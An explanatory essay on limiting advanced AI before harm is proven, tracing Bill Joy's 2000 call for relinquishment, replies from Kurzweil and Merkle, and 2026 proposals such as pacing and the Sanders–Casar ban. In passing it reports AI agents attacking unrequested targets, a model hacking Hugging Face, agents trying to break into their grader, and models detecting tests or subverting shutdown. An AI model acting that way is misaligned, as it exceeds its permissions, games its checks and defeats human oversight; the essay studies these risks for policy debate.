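# Limiting advanced AI before harm is proven: the calls for restriction and the case against relinquishment

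## What it means to limit a technology before it does harm

Pre-emptive restriction of a technology means limiting its development before the feared harm has happened, or before anyone can prove that it will. Governments can impose such limits by law, companices can adopt their own, and scientists can agree on them within their profession. The present argument goes back to April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine calling on the world to give up technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that he judged too dangerous to develop. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence, and it has reached the US Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence,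 which by most definitions does not yet exist.

Societies usually handle dangerous products in other ways. Liability applies after someone is injured, when they can sue and a court can make a careless manufacturer pay. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care, and no official has to guess beforehand what will go wrong. But liability works badly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, and it doesn't work at all when nobody is left to sue. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants AI developers to stay liable for carelessness but denies that liability is enough. The blogger thezvi quotes that denial with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

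Product safety rules apply earlier. A regulator keeps a new aircraft or drug off the market until it passes tests, which are based on long experience of crashes and failed trials. The manufacturer can keep developing the product in the meantime. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei took cars, aeroplanes and drugs as the right model for AI at its present stage, but allowed that the strongest systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Such systems would call for a different sort of law, like the controls on who may make and hold bomb material, which apply whether or not anyone intends to sell it.

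A rule that took effect only at release would have missed the trouble that unreleased AI has already caused. In the summer of 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

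Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. Whether a limit adopted today counts as pre-emptive therefore depends on the harm in question. AI has already caused some harm, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks among the documented cases. The harms behind the calls for a ban are far larger and have not happened. Officials who act early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

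### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model gains its abilities in a training run, an enormous computation on specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and engineers count it in chips or arithmetical operations.

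Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, uses roughly this definition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with 71,390 signatures. Sanders and Casar's bill defines the term more broadly. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone could therefore sign the petition and still think the bill bans too much. President Trump has also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports, so a White House promise to promote super intelligence may refer to AI of any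 kind.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that builds more capable AI, which may speed up further progress. The term covers varying degrees of human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from full self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involved.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires that systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".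 The Hugging Face attack comes closer to the European definition.

Frontier models now act as agents that plan, write software and use tools to reach a given goal. They can find and exploit security holes in real software, according to one of the researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a late-November essay, Amodei (2026) describes AI passing human ability "in domain after domain". AI also does a good deal of the work of building AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which takes the figure from the November essay. A Google manager said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Code is only part of research, though, and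 Amodei writes that models cannot yet build a successor unaided but may be able to soon. He dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of models.

### Seven kinds of limit

The limits that people propose for AI run from mild to severe. In rough order of strength:

1. Disclosure. Developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and otherwise build and sell what they like, as under California's law SB 53.
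2. Testing before release. Outside examiners test each powerful model and the government can block it, as Anthropic proposed for US law in June 2026.
3. If-then commitments. A developer promises in advance to take a protective step, up to stopping, if a model shows a stated capability or risk. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically take this form.
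4. Pacing. Capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build the next one.
5. A pause, or moratorium. Some kind of development stops for a time. An open letter of 2023 asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
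6. Conditional prohibition. Development stops with no end date until stated conditions hold. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has two: broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in.
7. Relinquishment. People give up a field permanently, and with it the pursuit of the knowledge behind it. Joy wanted this for, among other things, robots that might come to rival human intelligence.

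Disclosure and testing before release belong to the product safety tradition and leave development largely unrestricted. Pre-emptive restriction in the full sense begins with if-then commitments, and even these stop nothing unless a model meets the specified condition.

Policies along the scale differ most in who bears the burden of proof. An if-then commitment allows work to continue until somebody finds a danger, while a conditional prohibition stops work until somebody shows that it is safe. If the tests are inconclusive, which is quite likely with a new technology, the developer carries on under the commitment but waits under the prohibition. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban is about which of those defaults is more tolerable.

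This order is only rough, because limits also differ in breadth and starting date. A six-month halt to training is more disruptive at first than a permanent ban on something nobody can build yet. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

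Companies have also limited themselves. OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for a little over two weeks in 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei counts the delay as a step towards pacing, although it could also be called a short pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees, asks for the means to impose a limit later. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and thezvi thinks this let people sign who doubt that the time has come.

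### What a limit applies to

Equally severe limits can restrict very different things. Joy wanted to limit knowledge. A news report from the time, kept by IATP, quotes his wish to restrain dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The 2023 letter called for limits on training runs above a certain size, and American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to chips. Other proposals would limit capabilities. Sanders and Casar, for instance, want their agency to supervise the removal of a model's ability to subvert a shutdown command. Limits can also apply to uses. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid people to design nuclear or biological weapons with AI, and Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model for research on future models, except for safety work, without restricting the model itself.

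Limits that are easier to enforce tend to restrict more harmless work. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips serve medical research and weapons research, so limiting them restricts a great deal of harmless work. A limit on capabilities targets the danger much more directly. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute for his proposed law, though he gives no values for them. But someone has to measure the capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A limit on uses spares the most legitimate work, but it applies only after the dangerous system exists, when the only remaining safeguard is that people and the system obey the rule.

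### Accepting the danger, rejecting the ban

People have taken five positions on these choices. Joy argued that humanity should give up some fields because they are too dangerous. His critics replied that relinquishment was impossible, harmful or unnecessary, and some of them wanted to give up only particular dangerous designs. Supporters of prohibition today want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. Opponents of advance limits would let development continue and deal with harms as they appear. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". A fifth group, between supporters of prohibition and opponents of advance limits, would slow development now and stop it only if the evidence shows that this is necessary.

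The people who fear the technology most often do not want to ban it. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. Yet he opposed giving up whole fields, which he said would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground to less responsible people. In 2026, Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over much of the internet's machinery within 6 to 12 months, but he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

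Kurzweil and Amodei can consistently accept that a technology is dangerous and still oppose banning it. Supporting a ban also requires believing that it would hold, that it would prevent more harm than it caused, and that nothing milder would be enough, and they dispute these further claims. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful companies can build AI safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. A treaty that everyone kept ought to change his mind if rivals are the real obstacle, but it would not if his main reasons are the benefits and his confidence in safe development.

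People also disagree about how AI will turn out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The second expects the builders to lose control of it, with human extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. Both think superintelligence may come soon and would be immensely powerful, but the first camp has reason to hurry because it fears a rival's lead, while for the second it hardly matters who gets there first. The third camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic or military order, so it sees less need for emergency measures, whether to speed up AI development or to restrict it.

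The disagreement is mostly over four questions. Would clear evidence of danger arrive while people could still act on it? Could anyone enforce a limit against companies and states with strong reasons to cheat? What did past attempts to hold back a technology achieve? And would the benefits of delay outweigh the loss of cures and prosperity that would come later or not at all? On the last question, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on making AI reliably do what people intend. He thought such a delay made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them.

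## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had worked on computer networks for 25 years when he called for giving up dangerous technologies. He had led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix, an operating system that became standard in universities, and helped develop the programming language Java. Until then, such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, according to the news report kept by IATP.

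In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to autumn 1998, when Kurzweil joined him and John Searle, a philosopher who studied consciousness, in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil said that technology would advance faster and faster until people became robots or merged with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always taken such ideas for science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and was surprised to hear him call this a near-term possibility.

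Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage in it troubled him more than the rest. It describes two possible outcomes if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. In the first, people let the machines make more and more decisions, because the machines make better ones, until society is so complicated that turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour, so the elite can decide whether everyone else lives or dies. Joy learned only on turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called him criminally insane but still "saw some merit in the reasoning".

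Joy found similar predictions in *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected robots in a free market to displace people much as northern mammals had displaced South America's marsupials. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter and energy until humans could not afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support people for a long time. Joy took his worries to the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, who told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

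News about hardware made the matter urgent for Joy. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms, might never work, and he had expected computer chips to stop improving in about 2010. In the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics made from single molecules was now practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue until 2030, when ordinary computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. That October he gave a short early version of his argument in *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He already spoke of such computers and of misuse by small groups, but he asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become, and did not call for limits on knowledge until the essay.

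### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy's argument concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he thought more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but something that copies itself can do harm far beyond the original act. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he gave Walker the example of flu, which spreads from person to person and copies itself without a factory.

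Joy feared that genetic engineering could produce a plague that killed selectively, and that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo". The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost any product from molecules, and had warned that bacteria-like assemblers might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. Joy also thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it was a small step to a robot that made evolved copies of itself, and so to a rival species.

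Joy argued that small groups or even individuals could cause such disasters because the new technologies did not require large facilities or rare materials. Making a nuclear weapon takes plutonium or enriched uranium, and for a time it also took closely guarded information. Biologists and nanotechnologists, however, were moving their work onto computers, so a person with the right files and a fast machine could eventually design a weapon. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

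He was less settled about who the culprit would be. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) he said that he was not worried about commercial companies. Having disastrous technology in many firms' laboratories would be difficult to manage but not inconceivable, whereas giving it to every person in the world was unacceptable. Yet that year he also told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. These fears call for different limits. Secrecy may keep dangerous information from a lone attacker, but it does not stop a company from making a mistake with its own invention, and it may help the company hide the mistake.

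Joy noted that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, largely in their own laboratories, while competing companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Nobody profited from publicising the dangers. The last stage of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, was large and hard. Joy thought the decisive step to uncontrolled self-replication might be smaller and easier, and might come suddenly, surprising everyone as the first cloned sheep had.

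He then considered the alternatives. Some people suggested leaving Earth and colonising the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Joy asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and thought the colonists might well take their problems with them. Others wanted to build shields. Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He added that shields against robots and engineered organisms would not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He told Walker that defence has to be perfect because an attacker needs only one virus that works.

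Joy called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative". His argument depends on ruling out the other options, but he dismissed shields against plagues and robots in two sentences. Vaccines and disease surveillance don't obviously share the faults of a nanotechnological immune system. He also gave no probability of his own for a catastrophe, citing instead the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of making it through.

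Joy did not list what people should give up. He wanted to limit "certain kinds of knowledge" and the technologies that were "too dangerous", but he thought that rice with an added gene for vitamin A was probably a good thing, so he can't have meant all of genetics. He wrote that people would know what to relinquish if they could first agree as a species on what they wanted, but it would be hard to draft a law on that basis.

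### Inspectors, oaths and whistleblowers

Joy was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. By Joy's account, the government realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so its own research might arm terrorists and rogue states. This reasoning gives the leading country a self-interested reason to stop even if it doesn't trust other countries.

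To check that others had stopped, Joy wanted an inspection system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He expected verification to be difficult in proportion to how hard it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. As the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* pointed out that April, offensive and defensive research on biological weapons are almost identical, which made the biological weapons system an awkward model by Joy's own standard. The article also noted that several countries had ignored the treaty.

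Inspectors would also need to see information that companies prefer to hide. Joy hoped that new legal protection for inventions would make companies willing to disclose it. He suggested unpublished patents to Salon but immediately expressed doubt, because people might be accused of infringing patents they had no way to read.

The rest of the plan depended on the consciences of scientists and engineers. They would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on violations, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy repeated the suggestion at a conference in Maine, and The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* noted that a London group had already proposed such an oath. Whistleblowers could be useful to inspectors, since an insider often knows what a project is for when inspectors can't tell from the equipment. But an oath only binds people who take it seriously,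 and the "crazy people" Joy told Salon about would not.

Joy never settled who would run the system. In a speech at Harvard in May 2000, he stopped short of proposing a governing body but said that Americans might have to amend their Constitution to distinguish speech from weapons made of computer code, according to Castillo, in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, found little practical in the essay beyond the proposal of relinquishment. Joy later explained to Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. He said he had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon afterwards and wished more people had noticed it.

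### Why Joy would not wait

Joy conceded that the three fields could cure most diseases, lengthen lives and make goods far cheaper. He also conceded that enforcing relinquishment would take away some privacy and freedom of action, and that people would resist. He thought the situation in 1945 had been simpler, because governments could separate civilian from military nuclear work reasonably well and could detect a test by its radioactivity. He acknowledged that even weapons everyone already feared would be hard to give up, since the US Senate had recently rejected a ban on nuclear tests. In a telephone interview quoted in IATP's report, he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development.

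Joy wanted to try relinquishment anyway because he believed societies could not wait for the first accident before tightening the rules if that accident might be impossible to contain. Uranium has to be mined and refined, but anyone can copy an idea, and nobody can recall it once it is out. Joy quoted Churchill's remark that Americans do the right thing after examining every other alternative, and answered that with these technologies "to do the right thing only at last may be to lose the chance".

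The same premise makes his remedy hard to apply. If nobody can take back a discovery, a limit has to stop the research that leads to it, which means recognising that research beforehand. Yet Joy told Salon that predicting anything specific in these fields was extremely difficult. Without such predictions, a government would have to choose between a broad ban that loses many of the cures and a narrow one that might miss the dangerous discovery.

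### Does the argument fit AI in data centres?

Joy said that the dangerous technologies of the new century would not require large facilities, but training a frontier model does, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. In this respect training is closer to uranium enrichment, which Joy regarded as easier to control, than to designing a virus at home. Few companies can afford it, and Joy thought that managing a dangerous technology would be difficult but not inconceivable if only companies held it.

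The comparison with enrichment no longer holds once training is over. A finished model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy perfectly, and some developers publish theirs for download. AI can therefore multiply in a way that bombs cannot. But the copies need chips to run on, which people manufacture and could, at least in principle, switch off. An escaped model could spread only as far as it found computers to use, whereas Drexler's replicators would build copies of themselves from whatever they landed on.

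Joy called replication in computers a "nuisance" that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network, and contrasted it with damage in the physical world. That judgement holds up poorly now that much of the physical world runs on the internet, through which the swarm that Amodei fears would spread. Joy was already more worried by October 2003, when he said in *Joy After Sun* (Joy and Schlender, 2003) that a teenager could shut down all of corporate America with a minor change to an existing computer virus.

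Kaczynski's passage applies to AI much more easily than the argument about self-replication does. It requires only that machines make better decisions than people and that people let them decide, with no need for self-replication or terrorists. An AI in a data centre could meet those conditions as well as a robot could. Joy began with this worry but rested his case for relinquishment mostly on replication. One likely reason is that dependence on machines is very hard to ban. He observed that a series of small, individually sensible advances can add up to great power and great danger, and an inspector examining any one of them would find nothing to forbid.

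### The forecasts after 26 years

Joy thought that computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. With about three years to go, his forecast looks good for the intelligence but much less so for the robot. AI now exceeds people in many kinds of intellectual work, but no robot makes evolved copies of its own body. Joy had expected molecular electronics to provide the computing power, but it came from silicon chips that companies linked together in huge numbers. By December 2003 he again expected progress to come from silicon. He told Reiss that it would keep improving for at least a decade, by a factor of 100, or perhaps 1,000 with better algorithms.

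Assemblers were never developed, though Joy had called the breakthrough "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by 2020. He had also expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative before 2010. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, writes that nanotechnology has mostly meant better materials, such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. He dislikes Joy's essay and denies that it was prescient. He is right about the nanomachines, but he allowed only that AI had recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate, and that assessment is now out of date.

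Pethokoukis also suggests, without offering evidence, that fears like Joy's may have kept the US government's nanotechnology programme away from assemblers. If so, the prediction failed partly because people heeded the warning, and a kind of relinquishment happened without any treaty. A simpler explanation is that nanotechnology might not work, as physicists had once told Joy.

The record in genetics is mixed. Joy told his Harvard audience in 2000 that engineered pathogens were the most immediate threat. Within a few years scientists had assembled poliovirus in a laboratory, as he pointed out in The New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004), and by 2005 others had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918. Experts acquired roughly the powers he had feared, but the general public has not, and no terrorist is known to have released an engineered plague.

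A ban drafted from Joy's essay in 2000 would have devoted much of its text to molecular assemblers and might well have left ordinary software unrestricted.

### Joy's later remedies

Joy campaigned hard at first, and by October 2000 he was giving talks or publishing articles on the subject at least once a week, according to Dixon. He also signed a contract for a book, which ADTmag still described as forthcoming when he left Sun in 2003. That December he told Reiss that he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second offered remedies, but he was not satisfied with them. He stood by everything in the essay, but said that scientists should police themselves and that he was not asking the government to do it. He expected scientists to accept limits only after a catastrophe.

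By then he had become less supportive of prohibition. In his October 2003 interview with Schlender he called regulation "a very clumsy form of design" and said that raising the cost of harmful things was much better than prohibiting them. He was talking about the electricity grid, but he soon applied the idea to science. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* summarises the scheme Joy described in June 2004. Companies whose peers judged their research risky would have to insure themselves against catastrophe, and guilds of scientists could withhold dangerous information, such as the genetic code of the plague. The New York Times reported at the time that Joy put the chance of a "civilization-changing event" as high as 50%.

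Compulsory insurance may amount to a ban, although it sounds milder. In a footnote to the essay, Joy cited David Forrest's argument that under strict liability nobody ought to develop nanotechnology, because no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. An insurer who took that risk seriously would refuse to write the policy. Joy seems to have accepted this, since he told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that companies would end up withdrawing the most expensive products. Actuaries would then decide what to prohibit, and they would have to price disasters that have never happened.

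In October 2005 Joy wrote an article with Kurzweil, who had answered his essay five years earlier by calling for ethical guidelines and oversight. The US government had just put the full genome of the 1918 flu virus on the internet. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called this "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Under their proposal, scientists could still study flu and publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helps explain the virus's virulence, but would share the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. Kurzweil and Joy also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, the sort of shield that Joy had ruled out in 2000.

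He put money into defence as well. He told Huang that by June 2006 his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for work on pandemics, including antivirals, vaccines and faster diagnosis. It had dedicated another $100 million to new materials, including carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology. He still supported limits. In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, a talk from February 2006, he said that society must restrict individuals' access to "pandemic power", and that it also needed sensible defences because no restriction would stop every disturbed person. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk*, he said that better technology would not be enough, since the problem lay in how people managed technology. But he told Huang that he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century, "though we could make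 a pretty big mess".

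## The replies to Joy: why relinquishment was called impossible, harmful or unnecessary

Joy's essay drew replies within weeks, several from people who worked on the technologies he feared. Ralph Merkle had designed and simulated nanomachines with Drexler at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Kurzweil had written the book that first alarmed Joy, and he complained that he often had to defend Joy's forecasts against sceptics. Most of the critics attacked relinquishment, but some of their arguments conflicted. Kurzweil thought nobody could halt nanotechnology, while two researchers with ties to Xerox, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, pointed out that society had already slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops without banning either.

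### Is there a separate field to ban?

Kurzweil objected in October 2000 that nanotechnology was not a separate thing that people could give up. He called it the inevitable result of a great many projects throughout industry, with different goals, in which engineers were making things smaller. To show how far the useful and dangerous parts of technology depend on each other, he quoted Kaczynski, whose passage about dependence on machines had unsettled Joy. Kaczynski had observed that progress in medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics and computing, and a rich society to make the equipment. Kurzweil agreed that the parts depended on each other, but he judged the balance of good and harm differently from Kaczynski, who wanted to give up all of technology.

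Kurzweil's claim of inevitability has not held up well. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. The decade has three years left and nobody has built an assembler. Miniaturisation continued throughout, but it produced better computer chips, so the general trend did not determine which small machines people would build.

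The better argument is that dangerous and useful technologies are entangled, though Joy's own essay contains a reply to it. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept its vaccines and biology departments, even though the same skills serve both. Entanglement makes a ban harder to police, and more harmful if legislators draw it too widely. It doesn't mean there is nothing to ban, and Kurzweil didn't think it did. He wrote that if he and Joy disagreed, it was about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

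Joy's and Kurzweil's stated positions were fairly close. Joy published five suggestions in the *Washington Post*, which the physicist Freeman Dyson quoted in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. Joy asked for an oath for scientists, an international body to examine dangers in public, stricter liability backed by insurance, and international control of technologies too dangerous to sell. Relinquishment came last, and only for knowledge and technologies so dangerous that it would be better if nobody ever had them. Kurzweil could have accepted much of this, but he would not have accepted limits on the pursuit of knowledge across a whole field.

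### Giving up designs and keeping the field

Kurzweil called his alternative "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning that people would renounce particular dangerous designs and continue with everything else. His main example came from nanotechnology guidelines. Their central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Drexler and Merkle took part, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded.

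*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes several ways to meet that rule. A designer can make the machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that a machine that escapes soon runs out of it. The designer can also give the machine an expiry date, or encrypt its instructions so that one copying error scrambles all of them. The encryption is meant to prevent evolution, since a mutant would have no usable instructions to pass on.

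Kurzweil's other example was Merkle's "broadcast architecture". Drexler's original assembler, like a bacterium, carried a complete plan for copying itself. Freitas and Merkle instead keep the plan in a central computer, which sends instructions to many simple constructors. The constructors carry out the instructions as they arrive and store none of them, so they stop building if the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing alone, and think this is clearest when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

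Restrictions like these sacrifice little when a safe design does the same job. In June 2004 Drexler published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) presented this as an admission, since Drexler himself had warned about runaway replicators in 1986. If he was right, manufacturers could leave out self-replication without losing anything they wanted. Fine-grained relinquishment is much harder when the dangerous feature is also the useful one.

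This approach also depends on people complying. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More supported designs of this kind but expected less careful or less benevolent developers to refuse them. The guidelines were meant to counter this by restricting the means of development to people who accepted the rules, and by putting those who refused at a disadvantage in getting patents, technology and customers. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, endorsed the guidelines in June 2000, but this is weak evidence that companies would keep to them under pressure. Zyvex employed both Freitas and Merkle, who had helped draft them, and nobody yet had a replicator to give up.

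The guidelines reached Congress but had less effect than their supporters wanted. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### What would fine-grained relinquishment mean for AI?

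The closest thing in AI to the broadcast architecture is a model kept on the developer's own servers. Customers can use the model but never hold its files, so the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes the files permanently gives up both abilities. The AI equivalent of the rule against replicators that survive in nature would be a rule against models that can copy themselves onto other people's computers and keep running there. The guidelines also discouraged evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems. For AI, that might mean forbidding a model to build its successor with no human involved.

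In Merkle's design, the machines that replicate are unintelligent, and the plans stay in a central computer that people control. The analogy fails for AI because the central computer is itself the machine people are worried about. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face was an internal model, so keeping a model on the company's own premises is not enough if it can act through the network.

An engineer would have to design self-replication into a nanomachine on purpose, whereas most of an AI model's abilities come out of general training. Kurzweil's point about entangled technologies also applies to abilities within a single model, since the skill needed to find a security hole so that someone can close it would also let a model break out. Sanders and Casar's proposal to remove a model's ability to subvert a shutdown command is fine-grained relinquishment in much the sense Kurzweil intended,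 but it requires that somebody can find that ability, remove it without ruining the rest and check that it has gone.

A fine-grained rule for AI is therefore easier to write for what developers do with a model than for what the model can do. Developers can decide not to publish a model's files, connect it to the internet or let it run its own training. They can do this without understanding how the model works, though they need to notice if it gets round the rule.

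### Who carries on after a ban?

Kurzweil feared that banning broad fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Merkle raised the same worry in a June 2000 interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the computing society ACM. According to the extract in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that relinquishment had to be completely effective to work at all. If 99.99% of developers complied, the other 0.01% would be left to develop the technology.

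This follows only if the violators can do what the whole industry would have done. With a ten-thousandth of the people and money, they would normally take far longer, and they would no longer have everyone else's published results to build on. A few violators can keep up when the work is cheap, fits in an ordinary room and depends mostly on research that is already public. Making a pathogen from a published genome may come close to meeting those conditions. Training a frontier model currently doesn't, because it takes an enormous number of chips, but matching any given model tends to get cheaper as chips and methods improve. A ban on frontier training could therefore hold off small violators for some years, but not permanently. It might not hold off states, because a government can afford an industry of its own.

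Even where a small group can finish the work, Merkle's all-or-nothing conclusion is too strong. If 10,000 laboratories each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a ruinous accident, their combined risk is about 1% a year. If a ban closes all but one, the risk falls to one in a million, and the remaining laboratory would have to be 10,000 times as dangerous as the average to cancel the gain. A secret laboratory with poor equipment is probably not that dangerous, but a group that intends to release a plague could easily be. Merkle's argument therefore works much better against a ban meant to stop terrorists than against one meant to stop accidents, and Joy never settled which he feared more.

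Dyson gave a real example of large-scale cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and kept developing biological weapons until the country collapsed in 1991. Merkle's reasoning implies that the convention was worthless. Dyson opposed Joy's remedies, but he thought the world was far better off with the convention, even if nobody could verify it, because it gave governments legal grounds to complain and act when they found a weapons programme.

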